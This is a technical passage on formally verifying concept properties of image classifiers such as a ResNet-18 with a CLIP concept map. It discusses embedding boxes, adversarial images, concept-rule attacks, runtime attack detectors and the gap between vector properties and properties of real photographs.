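For $n = 2{,}100$ and 512 features, a new image has on average at most 0.49 features outside the limits, so at most 49% of new images can lie outside the box. The share would be about 39% if the features were independent and had no tied values. Correlated features would lower it. Features whose minimum is zero would also lower it, because a ResNet-18 embedding consists of averages of ReLU outputs, so no new image can fall below that minimum.

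The smaller boxes cover fewer new images. If the 11 groups of trucks with shared neuron patterns divided 2,100 images evenly, each box would be built from about 190 images, and a new image with the same pattern would have up to five features out of range on average. If the features were independent, fewer than one in a hundred such images would fall inside the box. The boxes with the lowest violations therefore probably cover the fewest new images.

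These estimates assume that the new image comes from the same source as the old ones. A different camera or heavy snow could move many features at once.

### Attacked images

Adversarial images don't come from the same source either. When Hu and colleagues attacked every RIVAL10 test image, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0%. Their method for locating errors attributed 93% of the resulting mistakes to the encoder. For truck photographs, the attack also changed how often most of the relevant predicates hold, including wheels > tail and metallic > long-snout. The frequency hardly changed for a few others, including rectangular > horns and long > ears.

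The images that the attack made the network classify as trucks are more of a problem for the idea of a formal explanation. They show planes, cats or other things, yet most of the truck predicates hold for them. The attack evidently moves the embedding to a place where both the head and the concept scores indicate a truck. If such an embedding lies inside the box, a proof that "truck" implies wheels > ears is correct for it, even though the picture may be of a cat.

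The same network kept 96.3% accuracy under an attack with a Euclidean radius, which Hu and colleagues describe as robustness. But they appear to have used 8/255 for this radius too, which allows a Euclidean change no larger than changing a single pixel value by eight brightness steps.

### What the concept scores measure

A proof also depends on what "wheels > ears" means. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only with respect to the interpretation that CLIP and the map give the concepts.

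The ResNet classifies the photograph of a plane as a ship, and so does CLIP when given the mapped embedding. Suppose a proof establishes wet > wings for every embedding in the box that the head assigns to "ship". The plane's embedding may well satisfy this because it resembles a ship's, even though the picture shows wings. If the box was drawn around everything the network calls a ship, and this photograph was among the images used, the proof covers it by design. The ResNet and the mapped version of CLIP also both classify a ship as a frog. *NLP Verification* uses the term "embedding error" for the corresponding problem with text, where a verified region contains the embedding of a sentence with the opposite meaning.

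Mangal and colleagues present both photographs as evidence that the two embedding spaces do not match perfectly. They argue that a perfect match is unnecessary, since one can test the mapped concept scores directly on images and attempt proofs only for concepts that do well in that test. They also expect larger vision-language models to represent concepts better.

Testing the scores is sensible but leaves two gaps. The test covers only real images, while the solver also searches the edges of the box, where nobody fitted or tested the map. A high success rate on trucks also does not show that the scores respond to wheels. If the map sent every truck embedding to the CLIP embedding of a typical truck, wheels > ears would hold for all of them, even for a truck whose wheels are hidden by grass. RIVAL10 labels each image's attributes, so one could check this by comparing trucks with and without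 visible wheels.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, also object that CLIP may not separate terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", a distinction that matters for stop signs. They add that the method reads concepts from a single late layer, although simple ones like color and shape may be clearer in earlier layers.

### The part of the network that the proof covers

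Mangal and colleagues conclude that "proofs are possible even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP", but the solver analyzes only the head, which has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11.2 million weights. The linear program's running time doesn't depend on the encoder's depth. Its result would also be the same for any other encoder that led to the same box and map, including one that gave every image the embedding of a truck.

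The comparison between proofs in embedding space and local robustness proofs is fair in that both cover only small regions. But a local robustness proof covers a set of images that a user can describe and recognize, while a user has to run the encoder on an image to find out whether it belongs to a box of embeddings.

Theorem 1 allows a split at any layer, so a verifier could include more of the network. Moving the last two residual blocks into the head would add about 100,000 ReLUs, roughly as many as in the CIFAR-10 network that the exact solver handled in 2019. That network had certified training, however, and its input was a small pixel box. Here the network would have ordinary training, and the input box would have 50,176 dimensions and be as wide as the variation among photographs of trucks, so the bounds would probably be far too loose.

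### Checking a concept over a pixel box

Because the strength predicates are linear, a proof can also start from pixels. The following is an inference from the published method, and there seems to be no published experiment that starts from pixels and computes bounds through a ResNet encoder.

The length of the mapped embedding cancels when two concepts are compared, so the violation of wheels > ears is

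$$v(x) = a \cdot \text{enc}(x) + k, \qquad a = M^{\top}(\hat q_{\text{ears}} - \hat q_{\text{wheels}}), \qquad k = d \cdot (\hat q_{\text{ears}} - \hat q_{\text{wheels}}) .$$

This has the same form as a class score, so a developer can compute $a$ and $k$ once and append them to the head as an eleventh output. The verifier then does not have to analyze CLIP or the map. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the general form of a query, in which a condition on the input together with the network must imply a condition on the output. A condition on the new output fits this form.

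If the verifier finds an upper bound below zero for $v$ over the pixel box, wheels are stronger than ears in every image there. For the weaker property that "truck" implies wheels > ears, it can also use the class scores. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of "truck" over class $i$. If there are numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$v(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in B ,$$

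the property holds, since at a counterexample $v$ and all the leads would be at least zero. The multipliers work like those for splits in β-CROWN.

Backward substitution through the encoder also avoids the false alarm from the two-feature case. Bounding the two features separately gives the box whose bad corner has a violation of 0.08. Substituting $(t,\; 0.3t)$ into the violation before bounding it gives $-0.16t$, which is at most $-0.064$.

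Such a query should be about as hard as a robustness query on the same network, because most of the computation goes into bounds for the hidden neurons, which are the same in both cases. The ResNet-18 in the experiment would therefore be hard to verify, since it is large and has ordinary training. A small ResNet with certified training would be a more realistic starting point. RIVAL10 uses the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so the list of predicates already exists, although CLIP may recognize concepts less well in CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixel images.

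A user would still want a robustness proof alongside the concept proof, because an implication is true wherever its condition is false. For example, "truck implies wheels > ears" can hold throughout a pixel box in which the network mostly predicts "cat".

Related work gives statistical guarantees instead. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies concept bottlenecks, which are classifiers that first predict concepts and then derive the class from them. It applies randomized smoothing to an image generator's latent variables and to the concepts, some of which it flips at random. The certificates hold with high confidence for limited changes to the latent variables or the concepts, but they don't bound the encoder's output over a set of pixel values.

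### Attacks on concept rules

A gradient attack can already search for violations by changing an image's pixels. Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed such attacks in a 2025 position paper, and Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested them. Their method adds small linear detectors for concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" to the hidden layers of a trained network, without changing the network's weights. Training the detectors requires labeled examples of each concept, which Con_spec does not need.

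To attack a rule, the program needs a number that measures how true the rule is. Take the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and suppose the outputs are 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.95 for "stop sign". Fuzzy logic can compute "red and octagonal" as the smaller value, 0.8, and "$p$ implies $q$" as the larger of $1 - p$ and $q$, which gives the rule a value of 0.95. The attack changes the pixels to lower this value. If "stop sign" falls to 0.1 while the other two outputs stay the same, the rule's value drops to 0.2.

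Every image that breaks this rule also fools the classifier in the ordinary sense, but an ordinary attack could also hide the red color, which would not break the rule. Other rules reveal mistakes that an ordinary attack does not target. For example, attacking "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although its octagon detector no longer responds.

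Dankworth and colleagues retrained networks on the images they found. The table shows the results for ResNet-8, a small residual network, on traffic signs. In the version with a shortcut, they had pasted a colored rectangle into the images of each class so that the network could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. The numbers are F1 scores, which account for both missed signs and false detections. A perfect score is 1.

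| Training data | Test images | No retraining | Ordinary attack | Concept attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | original | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | attacked | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| With shortcut | original | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| With shortcut | attacked | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Retraining helps a lot, but the kind of attack makes little difference. Dankworth and colleagues report a significant advantage for concept attacks on the larger networks with the shortcut. For ResNet-8 the gain is 0.02, while the scores vary by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. The attacks also had a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to change a picture visibly.

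The number of rules a network satisfies turned out to be a poor measure of its reasoning. A rule can hold because its concept detector never responds, as happened with the traffic sign detectors of Xie and colleagues.

These attacks complement the linear programs because each counterexample is an actual input to the complete network, so it can't be an artifact of the box. However, a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

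### Checking concepts while the system runs

Mangal and colleagues suggest using their properties as runtime checks, which would avoid the question of which images a box contains. Once the network has processed a photograph, its embedding is known, and checking wheels > ears for that photograph takes 512 multiplications and no proof. A proof would then be useful only for showing before deployment that a check can never fail.

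Hu and colleagues used their comparison of predicate patterns to detect attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. For each class, they recorded which of 324 predicates hold for at least 60% of the clean images and which do for attacked images that the network assigns to the class. The program flags a new image if its pattern overlaps more with the attacked pattern than with the clean one. In the table, PGD is the standard gradient-based attack, and FAB and FGSM are two others.

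| Attack, 8/255 | Attacked images flagged | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, per-pixel | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, per-pixel | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture | 63.1% | 84.7% |

The low rate for the Euclidean attack matters little, because that attack seldom changes the prediction. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one image in a hundred were attacked with per-pixel PGD, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. The patterns also came from the same kinds of attack as the test images. An attacker who knows about the check could also try to imitate the clean pattern.

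Two members of the original group have since included the map in a larger proposal. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes SemaLens, a set of tools for testing, debugging and monitoring vision networks in terms of concepts. One tool uses the map from a network's embeddings to CLIP's, and another would measure how well a set of test images covers features such as weather or time of day.

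The worked example is a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model helps translate this requirement into temporal logic, which can express that something must eventually happen. CLIP classifies each camera image by whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone, and a small automaton tracks the sequence. In the example, the monitor reports success from the third image onward.

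Mavridou and colleagues call this a research idea and do not measure how often the monitor is right. The monitor counts a statement as true when CLIP's similarity exceeds 0.4, although strength predicates were meant to avoid fixed thresholds like this one. It runs CLIP on the camera image, so it checks the scene rather than what the rover's own vision network has recognized.

### The embedding gap

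Researchers in programming languages have a name for the distance between a property of vectors and a property of the things they represent. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls it the embedding gap. In its account, a program uses a network $f$ through two translations,

$$u \circ f \circ e ,$$

where $e$ turns an object from the problem into a vector and $u$ turns the output vector back into something meaningful. A verifier proves a property of $f$. Someone then has to prove that this implies the desired property of $u \circ f \circ e$, and finally that the whole program behaves correctly. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language whose compiler connects these steps. "Embedding" here refers to the vectors that enter and leave the network, whereas a ResNet's embedding lies inside it.

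For a collision avoidance network like those for ACAS Xu, $e$ can be a simple rescaling of distances, angles and speeds, so a box of inputs corresponds directly to a range of flight situations. The concept proofs cover only the head, and $e$ consists of the camera and the entire encoder. As *NLP Verification* notes for sentences, such an embedding function has no inverse to turn a box of vectors back into a set of inputs.

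Extending the truck property from embeddings to photographs would require showing that the box contains the embedding of every photograph in the intended set, and that wheels > ears agrees with what a person would see in those photographs. If the set is a pixel box, a verifier could in principle prove the containment by bounding the encoder's outputs. Only tests on labeled photographs can show how often the scores agree with human judgment.
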